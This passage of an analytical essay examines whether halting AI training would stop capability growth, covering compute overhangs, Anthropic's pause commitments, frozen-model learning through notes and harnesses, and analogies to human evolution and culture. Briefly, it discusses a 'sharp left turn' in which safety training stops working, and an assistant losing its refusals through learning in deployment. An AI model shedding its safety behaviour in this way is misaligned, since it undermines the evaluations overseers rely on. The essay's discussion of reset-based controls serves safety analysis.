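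The best-known proposal for a halt is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked for work to make existing systems more accurate, safe and reliable, and did not want to stop AI development in general.

The letter appeared about a week after GPT-4 was released. In June, well within the proposed six-month pause, OpenAI released the updated version that ARC Evals later tested. Whether the pause would have prohibited that update depends on whether a fine-tuned GPT-4 counts as a system "more powerful than GPT-4". If it doesn't, labs could have kept using every enhancement that Davidson and colleagues studied. If it does, labs would have needed to decide how much improvement from fine-tuning was too much, and how to measure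 it.

Even a stricter rule against all training would leave people free to write better harnesses, build chips and use existing models for research. In the 15-fold illustration, a two-year halt would remove two years of progress from training. Users might still see the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.1 years of progress on tasks that suit the available enhancements, and less on others. Capability would grow substantially more slowly, but it would not stay where it was.

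Critics of a pause worry more about what happens when it ends. Chips and ideas could accumulate while large training runs are banned, and the first run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in capability. People usually call this stored-up potential an overhang. In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used this argument against proposals for a pause.

Suppose a halt lasts two years, and the computation available for a single run keeps growing 5-fold a year, to 25 times its earlier level. Suppose also that algorithmic research slows because nobody can try ideas at full scale, so it contributes a factor of 3 over the two years instead of 9. The first large run after the halt can then use 25 × 3 = 75 times the effective compute of the last one before it, a jump equal to about 1.6 years of ordinary progress.

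Without the halt, effective compute would have grown 225-fold over the same period, so even after the jump, AI is less advanced than it would otherwise have been. Critics can object that the jump would give developers and governments little time to adapt, whereas ordinary progress would have produced several intermediate models whose faults they could study. Supporters can answer that the halt would have given people two extra years to study the existing models and prepare.

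How much progress is stored up depends on what else stops. Companies might order far fewer chips if they could not use them for training. If available computation grew only 2-fold a year, the jump would be 4 × 3 = 12-fold, or about 0.9 years. But companies also need chips to run their models, and would keep buying them if demand grew. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies that had caught up with their old trend after a pause and found no clear example. AI could be an exception, because developers can move chips from running models to training them without building anything new.

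Research done by existing models could have the opposite effect. If they helped researchers keep algorithmic progress at its old pace during the halt, the stored-up factor would be 25 × 9 = 225, and the first run afterwards would catch up completely, apart from the time that training takes. Whether this is realistic depends on how much researchers can learn about training methods without training any networks. Models can propose new methods and check the mathematics, but someone has to train networks to find out which methods work. A halt that exempted small experiments would allow much of this work to continue. Prohibiting them would slow algorithmic progress more but would be much harder to enforce.

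Developers could take the jump in several steps. Under Anthropic's first policy, a developer would have stopped to test at 4, 16 and 64 times the old effective compute on the way to 75 times. Ending a halt with a rule like this would bring back some of the intermediate models. But the rule would have to bind every leading developer, because each would be under pressure to make up for lost time.

Competition also makes it hard for one company to stop alone. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It no longer commits to pausing whenever it cannot keep risks low. It says it will delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall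 short. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but think dropping the earlier commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They add that if the obstacle is getting developers to act together, the company should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic's earlier commitment, in its 2023 policy, would have stopped training without stopping the AI. The company promised to plan its finances for a pause in scaling, during which its partners would keep access to the models they already had. Those models would have passed their safety tests, but customers could have kept building new tools around them. Anthropic's tests every three months were meant to catch capability gains from such tools, and they would have been as necessary during a pause as before it.

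## Whether a strong mind can be run without improving

In the cases measured so far, a frozen model did better because people, or software they set up, gave it more tokens, better notes or a better harness. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen asked whether anyone could shut down an AI's improvement without shutting down the AI. He suspected that a strong enough mind would improve simply by working, without such help.

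### The argument in four steps

Benson-Tilsen gave several loosely connected reasons, which fit together roughly like this:

1. A mind far more capable than the minds around it understands things that they don't. It can't have copied that understanding from them, so it must have created it.
2. The source of this creation comes to lie inside the mind, because its makers don't know how to build such a source directly.
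3. Inside the mind, learning and acting use the same parts.
4. The mind therefore can't act without also learning, and it becomes more capable for as long as it runs.

He calls the source of something new its "ex quo", Latin for "out of which". Most new things have several sources at different distances. When a scientist has an idea, the near source is whatever she was thinking about just then. The development of her brain is a more distant source, and human evolution is more distant still. For a neural network, the distant source is the training that people set up. The features that earlier updates built into the network are a nearer source, because they determine which small change to the weights will help next.

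Benson-Tilsen thought that almost all creation in the AI systems of 2023 depended on training. A single run might create a little, but the system kept hardly any of it. He therefore accepted that developers could freeze those systems. A strong mind would be different, because training would have found a network with its own way of learning how to learn, and many of the mind's newest abilities would come from this inner learner. Pausing the training would not stop the inner learner, just as freezing human genes would not stop science.

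Benson-Tilsen supports the third premise with examples of ordinary work that is hard to tell apart from invention. A chess player knows that it is good to bring pieces into play early. But in a particular position, the best move may be one that blocks her own bishop and stops the opponent's plan. She has to work out what the general idea means here, and he thinks this kind of work makes up much of creativity. Early scribes did something similar when they had no symbol for a word. They might combine the sign for "mouth" with a sign for the word's first sound. Each combination solved a small problem, and over time the solutions added up to new scripts.

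These reasons are better evidence that the two are hard to separate than that separating them is impossible. Benson-Tilsen himself writes that separating them would require more understanding, and that people can already crudely suppress some human creativity with sedatives or punishment.

The step from the first premise to the second also has a counterexample, at least in a narrow field. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without copying human games. Its new understanding came from the training loop, which produced games and updated the weights, so a developer who stopped the loop would keep a superhuman player that got no better. Benson-Tilsen could answer that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and that a mind dealing with the whole world would have to do much of its learning while running.

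The first premise is open to doubt too. Benson-Tilsen later debated AI progress with the researcher Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski discusses the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. A model that reached it would answer questions better than any human expert without inventing any new concepts. Demski says such a model could be dangerous, and it could still be frozen. He concedes that the models he had used were far from this. They explained category theory, a branch of mathematics, flawlessly but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way.

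In the same dialogue, Benson-Tilsen says that language models don't gain ideas "originarily", meaning that the ideas don't originate with them. He thinks a child mostly works out for herself what a chair is and then attaches the word, whereas a language model acquires the finished concept. If he is right, his 2023 argument doesn't yet apply to any language model.

### Reasoning that a model throws away

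Benson-Tilsen anticipated that a mind might avoid improving by doing the creative work a task requires and then forgetting it. He called this "a delicate, probably unnatural carving". A reader objected in the comments that neural networks already do this routinely. They reason at length, the software discards the reasoning, and the weights don't change. If engineers arrived at this separation without trying, it can hardly be delicate and may not be unnatural.

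Benson-Tilsen replied that when people carry out certain language tasks, they do something crucial to their intelligence that a language model doesn't do, even when it performs the same tasks well. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test. If working well while frozen rules a system out as a strong mind, no frozen system could be a counterexample. To avoid this, he would need to name something a frozen system can't do, such as building a new field of knowledge.

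Wang and colleagues trained networks to play bandit games, and the training put a learner inside them, as the second premise requires. But after training, the networks got no better from one episode to the next, because the software cleared their activations each time. An inner learner therefore doesn't lead to lasting improvement unless the system can also keep what it learns.

Another comment is more worrying for anyone who relies on this. It argued that long-term memory is useful, so people will add it, and that capable models may start building it for themselves. A reply gave a reason against adding memory, which is that it can accumulate odd behaviour, and said Microsoft had shortened conversations with its Bing chatbot to limit this.

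The pressure to add memory has grown since then. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models, and that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers largely treat continual learning as managing context, the text the model reads.

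Models also differ in how well they use their notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The paper predicts that newer models will handle notes better. If so, the separation that the first commenter pointed to will weaken even if nobody changes a deployed model's weights.

### Patient H.M.

Amnesia provides a human test of the third premise. In 1953 a surgeon treated the severe epilepsy of Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American who became known as patient H.M., by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison's measured IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 less than two years afterwards. He could hold a conversation and keep a number in mind as long as nothing distracted him. But he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events.

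The psychologist Brenda Milner later had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Over three days of practice he made fewer and fewer mistakes, although he could not remember doing the task before.

H.M.'s IQ scores support the critics of the third premise. After his surgery, he could solve the problems in an intelligence test as well as before, but he added almost nothing to his knowledge. The surgeon had separated problem-solving from learning by accident, so the separation did not require a deep understanding of the mind.

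Milner's result supports Benson-Tilsen's argument. H.M. kept another kind of learning, which relied on parts of the brain that the surgeon had not removed, though someone judging by his conversation might have concluded that he could no longer learn. A developer who freezes a model's weights and deletes its notes could likewise wrongly conclude that the system has stopped learning, if it also learns through an adapter or a folder of saved programs.

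An intelligence test consists of problems that take seconds or minutes. To reach the frontier of a science, a person has to build on what she learned last month and last year, which H.M. could no longer do. He had also acquired his knowledge and habits of thought before the operation, when he could still learn from what he did. His case shows that a human mind can keep working at roughly its old level after one kind of learning stops. It is not evidence that such a mind could go far beyond everyone else's, or that it could have become strong without that kind of learning.

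### Generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, offers a more precise test in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Suppose someone locks a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out with more and better mathematics than they had when they went in, though nobody gave them any new data. Byrnes thinks that progress of this kind has three ingredients:

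- generation, which produces new ideas or variants;
- selection, which keeps the better ones;
- open-ended accumulation, which builds further ideas on those that survived.

Natural selection has all three, and so does science. Selection can come from outside, through an experiment or a program that checks proofs. It can also come from what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. People developed mathematics for centuries without proof-checking software, so they must have relied on discernment. Discernment also improves with practice. Byrnes considers it essential in fields such as law, business strategy and moral philosophy, where no program can check the answer.

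The frozen systems of 2026 clearly have the first ingredient. Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems contained mathematics that nobody had written down before.

Selection works well where a program can check the result, as Lean did for those proofs, and less well elsewhere. Brown and colleagues nearly always had a correct answer somewhere among 10,000 attempts, but more often than not they couldn't pick it out without an answer key. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones check their own work better. But when current models wrote themselves instructions before trying a task, they still tended to do worse than without them, which suggests that they are worse at judging their own ideas than at producing them.

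Byrnes's judgement about the third ingredient is now dated. In January 2025 he wrote that publicly available models did not have the full set "to any significant degree". He thought they were weakest at selection that accumulates. A person who sees that a belief is wrong can discard it permanently, and the next edition of a textbook leaves out ideas that have failed. He saw nothing comparable in language models, which could accumulate only within a context window or during training. He added that, as far as he knew, AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture.

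The remark about conjectures is out of date, and the claim about accumulation should be narrowed, because harnesses now give frozen models storage that outlasts the context. Memento-Skills rewrites a skill after a failure and keeps the new version only if it passes a test, which is much like correcting a textbook. The Darwin Gödel Machine did the same with an agent's own code for 80 rounds. Frozen systems now have all three ingredients to a measurable degree where something outside the model can check the results.

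The term "open-ended" is harder to justify. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the system never accepted a second lesson about the same kind of problem, and the second round of harness improvement in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* gave mixed results. The longest of these experiments ran for weeks, while people have built on one another's mathematics for thousands of years.

Formal mathematics is probably where a frozen system would come closest to passing the locked-building test. Suppose the system has a month to run, a disk, and the proof checker Lean. The model proposes statements and proofs, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the harness saves the rest in a library that later instances can use. The system would almost certainly end the month with more proven theorems than it started with, even though its weights hadn't changed.

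Whether it would have better mathematics is less clear. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is worth having, so a library can fill up with millions of true but useless statements. The harness could count how often later proofs use each theorem and discard those that go unused. This would be a crude substitute for judgment, and a system relying on it might take a long time to recognise the value of a definition that becomes useful only after a hundred further steps.

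### Whether notes can hold a new field

By March 2026, Byrnes had come to distinguish "real" continual learning, which permanently changes a model's weights, from storing information in notes or long contexts (*You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, 2026). Real continual learning can build new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones, with no obvious end. He argues that notes and long contexts keep track of information but don't create understanding, and that no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5, for example. He says that human-like geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would come out with entirely new sciences, but he expects that language models with fixed weights would not.

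In his main thought experiment, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked to solve hard problems and extend the theory. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and both depend on other ideas. A student spends weeks learning these ideas, and her brain changes as she does, so a page that was gibberish in the first week is clear by the fourth. The model processes the whole book anew for each token it writes, using the same weights it started with.

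The main technical point in this argument is a limit on sequential steps. In a transformer, information from earlier tokens moves only upwards through the layers, so a model with 32 layers has 32 steps in which to build one idea on another before it must produce a token. That token then goes back in at the bottom. Over T tokens the model can take 32 × T sequential steps, but what the upper layers work out can reach the lower layers only through the choice of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each choice carries at most 17 bits.

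One of Byrnes's critics replied that tokens can carry a great deal of information if the model chooses them well. A model might work out what a matrix is and write itself a short explanation. When it reads the explanation back, its lower layers can form a rich representation of the idea, which stays in the cached activations, where later tokens can attend to it. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes only add more of the same. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that learning in context probably recombines representations the model already has.

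The theorems about written reasoning imply only that a transformer with suitable weights could in principle simulate a student. Byrnes accepts this but considers it irrelevant to what real models do. CL-bench, which uses invented laws and programming languages, gives more direct evidence. Models solved some of its tasks, so they can use some new concepts that exist only in their context. But its contexts are much shorter than a textbook, and the models did worst when they had to find the rules themselves.

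Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. It would be expensive because it requires pretraining a capable model from scratch on filtered text. A cheaper version could use a small branch of mathematics invented after a model's training data ended, though that branch would build on older ideas the model has already learned.

If Byrnes is right, freezing a language model's weights limits how capable it can become, and developers can stop its deeper learning while still running it. This would be reassuring about today's frozen models but less so about their successors. To build a system that can found new sciences, developers would have to let it change its weights as it works, which would make it much closer to the mind in Benson-Tilsen's argument. A frozen model may also be able to do a lot despite its limits. As the same critic pointed out, AI research has well-developed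 concepts and many easy improvements left, so a model might automate much of it without having to invent anything like linear algebra.

### Making a system forget

The third premise is that nobody can remove the learning from a strong mind and leave the rest working. Even if that is true, an operator can run a software system without carrying over what it learns, by saving a complete copy, letting the system learn freely during one task, and loading the saved copy before the next. This works however closely learning and acting are entangled, because it restores the whole system. It also suits networks with test-time training layers, which would stop working properly if someone froze the part that learns.

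A complete reset has to cover the context, cached activations, notes, saved programs, adapters and any fast weights. Traces outside the system are harder to erase. An agent that maintains a company's code leaves comments and helper functions in it, and the next instance reads them. Because the code then also serves as the agent's memory, an operator can't erase that memory without losing the agent's work.

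Resets waste the most time in jobs that require a lot of preparation. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes to learn its way around a client's files and 10 minutes for each task after that. Twenty tasks take 230 minutes if it remembers the files, and 800 if the operator clears its memory after each task. The agent can also repeat a mistake until a person changes its instructions. Resets limit improvement only between tasks, so an agent can still learn for a month if a single task lasts that long.

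A read-only memory keeps more of the benefit. The system can consult its notes, but only people, or a separate process that they control, can add to them. In the simulated bank, Mistral Large did much better with a locked store of Claude's lessons than with no memory. Reviewing new lessons takes staff time and delays their use. If reviewers approve them once a week, the system can repeat a known mistake for up to a week. Reviewers may also approve a note whose effect they don't foresee, and a busy company will be tempted to approve everything.

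The operator can also keep contexts short, which limits how far a model can build on its own ideas within one session but also rules out long jobs. A model that can take in only 10,000 tokens can't compare two long contracts, and it would probably fail at AISI's long simulated attack on a company's network. The limit is meant to prevent dangerous tasks like that attack, but it would also prevent a long and useful repair. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a saved memory does the same job as compaction, so an operator who shortens the context while letting the harness pass summaries along mostly restores the memory that the limit removed.

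Even an imperfect reset helps keep safety tests valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, imagines a programming assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. If the assistant then learns by changing its weights, it may overwrite its safety training, because the same weights hold both its skills and its refusals. An operator who restores the tested version every night can at least say which system the evaluators approved. But the assistant then loses everything it learned that day, while a competitor's assistant may keep what it learns.

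## The comparison with freezing human evolution

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay tested his reasoning by comparing AI training to human evolution. If genetic evolution stopped, the reader wrote, people would stay about as clever as they are, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans who keep evolving aren't on a path to becoming much cleverer. Similarly, being able to stop training a network and keep running it is no evidence that training can't produce a very strong mind. The reader admitted that the analogy wasn't great.

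Benson-Tilsen liked the comparison but denied having drawn that conclusion about networks. He replied that evolution had already built something that works things out for itself, so new abilities would keep appearing after evolution stopped. He thought training might one day put a learner like that inside a network, though he would have been surprised if the architectures he knew of in 2023 did this. He also thought the two cases differed in an important way, because it is easy to imagine turning off evolution but harder to get a person to work things out without also getting better at it.

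Human genes have changed little since people began to farm, yet in that time people have built cities and computers. The comparison is appealing because this seems to be a real example of progress with evolution nearly frozen. Applying it to AI requires knowing how much of the change came from genes, how much from individuals becoming more able, and how much from knowledge that people share. It also requires deciding what in an AI corresponds to genes, and researchers who use the comparison disagree about that.

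### How much human genes have changed

Freezing evolution would mean keeping every gene variant as common in each generation as in the one before. Children would still differ from their parents and would still learn.

Human genes have kept changing. In a 2024 preprint, the geneticists Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 living people. They found 347 places in the genome where natural selection had very probably made some variants more common and others rarer. For example, the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years. The variant that lets adults digest milk also spread through Europe after people there began keeping dairy animals.

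Some of these changes may have affected the mind. Combinations of variants that are now associated with higher intelligence-test scores and longer schooling became more common over the period. But those associations come from modern industrial societies, so nobody knows what the same variants did for early farmers.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average genetic score fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, and the underlying decline may have been two or three times faster. Over the same 80 years, Icelanders spent more time at school, and people elsewhere invented antibiotics, computers and spacecraft. The genetic change did not produce these advances, since it was tiny and in the opposite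 direction.

Older evidence also suggests that the genes people needed were in place long before the growth began. Farming arose independently in about six parts of the world, including the Americas, whose people had been separate from those of Eurasia since the last ice age. Both populations later developed cities and writing. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had brains capable of developing all three.

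The date of the freeze matters, though. If evolution had stopped two million years ago, when human ancestors had much smaller brains and simple stone tools, there would probably be no science. Even a freeze 200,000 years ago might have done harm, because the brain's wiring may have kept improving after skulls reached roughly their modern form. Freezing a model also keeps it at whatever stage it has reached, and GPT-4 straight out of pretraining could do hardly any of METR's tasks.

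### A model of how skills accumulate

If genes changed so little, people must have been passing on more and more knowledge. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a simple mathematical model of when this works.

In his model, N people each try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Copying is hard, and the most common result falls short of the original by an amount a. Results also vary, with a spread b, so now and then a learner does better than the person they copied. The next generation copies whoever did best. The average skill then changes in each generation by

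−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

The logarithm appears because the best of N attempts gets better as N grows, but ever more slowly. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the kind of distribution Henrich assumed.)

Take a difficult skill, with a = 7 and b = 1. In a group of 100 people, the average falls by about 1.8 units per generation. In a group of 10,000 it rises by about 2.8. The two effects balance at

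N = exp(7 − 0.577), or about 616 people

A group smaller than this slowly loses the skill, while a larger group keeps improving it. These values of a and b are only illustrative. For an easier skill, with a = 4, about 31 people are enough.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians once made bone tools but later stopped, and by the time Europeans arrived, their tools were simpler than those on the mainland. Henrich argued that a population of a few thousand had been too small to keep up the most difficult skills.

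Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this explanation in 2016, arguing that the model links population to skill only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological record and with what anthropologists know about living societies. One such condition is that everybody copies the best person. If everyone copies their own parent instead, the change per generation no longer depends on population size, N. It becomes −a + 0.577 × b, which is a loss of 6.4 units in the example.

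Laboratory work gives the idea some support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people pass on instructions for making virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups preserved and improved the designs better. Such a game is weak evidence about 10,000 years on an island, and researchers still dispute the effect of population size in prehistory. The criticism is less of a problem for the more modest claim that skill can grow for generations without genetic change if learners can tell good examples from bad ones and copy them well enough.

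### Cleverer people or more knowledge

Even individuals would not necessarily stay about as clever if human evolution were frozen. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, which is known as the Flynn effect. Over fifty years, that adds up to about 15 points, or one standard deviation. In some countries, scores have since fallen.

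Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested in 2018 whether genes could explain such changes, using Norwegian conscription test results for men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then declined. If families with lower scores had had more children, or if migration had changed the population, the decline would have appeared between families but not between brothers. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the full rise and decline when they compared brothers. Brothers inherit a random mixture of the same parents' genes, so a later-born brother has no systematic genetic disadvantage. The cause must lie in something that changed during those years, such as schooling or how young people spent their time, but they could not identify it.

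People's measured ability can therefore rise or fall considerably while their genes stay much the same. Some of the twentieth-century gain may reflect familiarity with abstract puzzles more than a general improvement in thinking, much as a better prompt can raise a model's score by drawing out an ability the model already had.

The Norwegian decline also shows that individual ability can fall while shared knowledge grows. The men born after 1975 took the test in the 1990s and 2000s, when the spread of the web and mobile phones gave them far more tools and information. With a search engine, a person with a slightly lower score can answer questions that a higher-scoring person could not answer in 1970.

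A person tested alone resembles a model in a plain harness, and a society with its libraries, schools and machines resembles a large system. Both could still change with genes frozen, but nearly all the growth in capability since farming began has been in the society. Anyone using human history as a guide to frozen AI should therefore look mainly at what the whole system stores and passes on, rather than at what one instance can do alone.

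### Three ways to match humans with AI

Anyone using the comparison has to say which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Three writers have given different answers, and stopping training means something different under each one.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman points out that training looks very unlike human learning. People have no separate phases for learning and acting, they pick up a skill from a few examples, and they don't suddenly lose one skill when they learn another. A language model also needs far more text than any person could read. Buckman argues that these differences disappear if gradient descent corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. Evolution, too, was slow and used a vast amount of experience. Gradient descent and evolution are also linked mathematically,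 since under some assumptions the expected change in an inherited trait follows the gradient of fitness.

Buckman himself lists some weak points in the comparison. Language models already have more parameters than human DNA can hold. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte at two bits each. Kimi K2's weights take up a terabyte, about 1,300 times as much. A model at the start of a session is also far more capable than a newborn. He suggests that training may put more information into weights than evolution put into genes.

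If this mapping is right, halting training is like freezing genes. Each instance would keep learning from its context, and if the harness saved what it learned, later instances could build on it. But an instance's "lifetime" is short. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which a person could read in 50 hours.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, compares training to learning within a lifetime. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) likens evolution to the search for a good architecture and settings, which uses comparatively little compute, and gradient descent to whatever rule the brain uses to adjust its connections. A frozen model then resembles an adult whose brain has lost its plasticity, the ability to change those connections. Such a person would keep old skills and could follow a conversation, much as the amnesiac H.M. did, but would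 learn nothing that lasted.

In an exchange with a reader, Pope said he thought that learning only in context would greatly limit how well a model copes with new fields, because the model can sample from the distribution that training gave it but can't update that distribution. As an extreme example, he noted that a text-only language model classifies images badly when prompted with examples, though training can turn it into a capable model of images and text. He also cited a study in which fine-tuning a small number of weights beat in-context learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues later found the reverse, but on familiar kinds of tasks, such as repairing Python code, so their result doesn't refute Pope's claim about new fields.

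Byrnes agrees with Pope that training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and specifies more clearly what the genes correspond to. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares the human genome to a code repository for training and running an agent that plays Pac-Man. Training the agent corresponds to growing up, and the trained agent to an adult. Evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for a few settings in the code.

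On this view, freezing human evolution would be like banning changes to the code that trains models while everyone went on training them. A halt to training would be much stricter, as if people kept their genes but stopped learning. Human history since the invention of farming would be no guide to such a halt, because people never stopped learning in that time.

| Mapping | What corresponds to the genes | What a frozen model resembles | What to expect from a halt to training |
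|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | The weights | A person with fixed genes who can still learn | Learning goes on in each session, and accumulates if something saves it |
| Pope | The architecture and settings | An adult brain without plasticity | Old skills remain, but progress in new fields is weak |
| Byrnes | The code for training and running the model | An adult who has stopped learning | The same, and a greater loss for future systems that learn as they work |

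Pope's and Byrnes's mappings differ more in their implications for future AIs than in their predictions for today's models. Byrnes thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs, like human adults, will never really finish learning. Halting the training of such a system would interfere with its ordinary work.

No single mapping fits a language model well, because pretraining produces a procedure for learning from context, as evolution produced a brain that can learn, but also fills the weights with facts that people learn only after birth, such as the capital of Norway. The small bandit-playing networks of Wang and colleagues fit Buckman's comparison better, because they had to learn the answer to each new game within the episode. It is often hard to tell whether a large language model's answer came from something like inheritance or something like experience.

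### Why humans pulled ahead

Pope wrote his essay against the argument that AI development will follow the pattern of human evolution. Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general while its safety training stops working. They often cite human history, in which evolution worked slowly for a very long time and then the brains it had produced advanced human abilities much faster than evolution had. By analogy, training might produce an inner learner that improves much faster than training itself. Only the claim about abilities matters for a halt to training. If the analogy holds, a company might stop training just after this faster inner learning had begun.

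Pope explains the human case by a peculiarity of evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, and then it dies and nearly everything it learned is lost. Only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. With two brain updates a second and 20 years to a generation, one person's brain makes

2 × 20 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for every single step of evolution. Once people could pass on some of their learning through culture, a little of this enormous effort began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope reckons, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

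The estimate is very rough. It treats an update to a brain and a generation of natural selection as comparable units, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. The figure of one part in 10,000 is a guess that he meant to be conservative. Even if it were wrong by a factor of 1,000, culture would still be about 100 times faster.

Pope argues that AI developers have no reserve like this to release. They put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result, instead of spreading it over millions of learners that they delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing earlier training would add little because the latest model uses so much more computation than its predecessors. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together use only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Pope also points to experiments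 with training in two nested loops. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

Pope thought rapid progress was possible because AIs might speed up AI research, or collect new training data much faster than people can. During a halt to training, AIs could still do research, but nobody could use the new data to update a model's weights.

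The essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which led AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit to write a full reply. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (Kulveit, 2023), he calls Pope's account of evolution somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers transmit useful microbes, and beavers leave their dams to the next generation. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another monkey do the same, which looks like a good channel for imitation. Kulveit asks why no other species had taken advantage of the channel if it had existed for so long.

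He prefers a different explanation, in which culture is a new kind of replicator. Ideas spread from brain to brain and compete, as genes do, and at some point human ideas began to spread faster than they died out. If each person who knows an idea passes it on to 0.9 others on average, only half a per cent of the original number remain after 50 rounds. With an average of 1.1, the number grows 117-fold. Fire and trade could then follow quickly.

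To show why this matters for forecasts, Kulveit imagines a world in which human ancestors could cast a useful spell by repeating exactly the right 128 bits. For a million years, they might have had more than enough capacity to pass on 128 bits and still lacked the right ones. Progress there would come in jumps. Kulveit argues that nobody knows the cause well enough to rule out such jumps. He doesn't claim that human history worked this way, and he is sceptical of anyone who draws strong conclusions from that history.

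Pope had already answered an earlier, shorter version of the objection. He said that animals already pass on as much knowledge as their means of transmission allow. A young chimpanzee may get a head start from its mother, but it passes on about as much as it received, so each generation begins at the same level. Human culture can pass on more with each generation. If animals and humans both start with 10 units of knowledge, and only humans add one unit per generation, then after 100 generations the animals still have 10 units and the humans have 110.

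Henrich's formula shows how Pope and Kulveit could both be partly right. With a = 7 and b = 1, a group of 500 people has culture, but the difficult skill declines by 0.2 units a generation. In a group of 700, it gains 0.1. Both groups have the mechanism Pope describes, learning that outlives the learner, but a small change in circumstances switches the result from loss to growth, as Kulveit suspects. Under the formula, then, a group can pass on learning without accumulating any. The formula can't settle what happened, since Vaesen and colleagues dispute its assumptions.

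Kulveit points out that when someone explains a new idea to GPT-4, a frozen model, none of it carries over to a new conversation. He considers this an obvious waste, the kind that Pope says AI lacks. In the heavy-use case that Snell and colleagues considered, running the model takes about seven times as much computation as training it did. If systems began to save everything they learned in use, the extra learning might amount to several times the original training. That would be a large change, but far smaller than the factor of a billion in Pope's account of human evolution.

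The comparison with training no longer applies during a halt. A system can then accumulate only what it saves from its own use and what people add.

### Whether the human jump is evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to Pope's broader claim that if the cause of the human jump doesn't apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI. Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine a history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, with gradual gains throughout, and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as they could. Anyone in that world would surely worry less about sudden jumps in AI, he argued, so the actual history must be a reason to worry more. He also thought Pope's two routes to fast progress looked very much like culture. AIs that improve AI training resemble people who work out better ways to teach, and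 AIs that gather training data resemble people who write textbooks.

The general theory is that processes which build learners tend to produce a sudden jump. Pope replied that the human jump supports this theory only if the jump would have been less likely were the theory false. He thinks it was nearly certain either way, because so much learning was lost between generations that any species able to pass on its knowledge would have advanced rapidly.

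Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent belief in the general theory, and suppose the theory makes the human jump certain. What they should believe after learning about human history depends on how likely the jump was if the theory is false:

| Chance of the human jump if the general theory is false | Belief in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |

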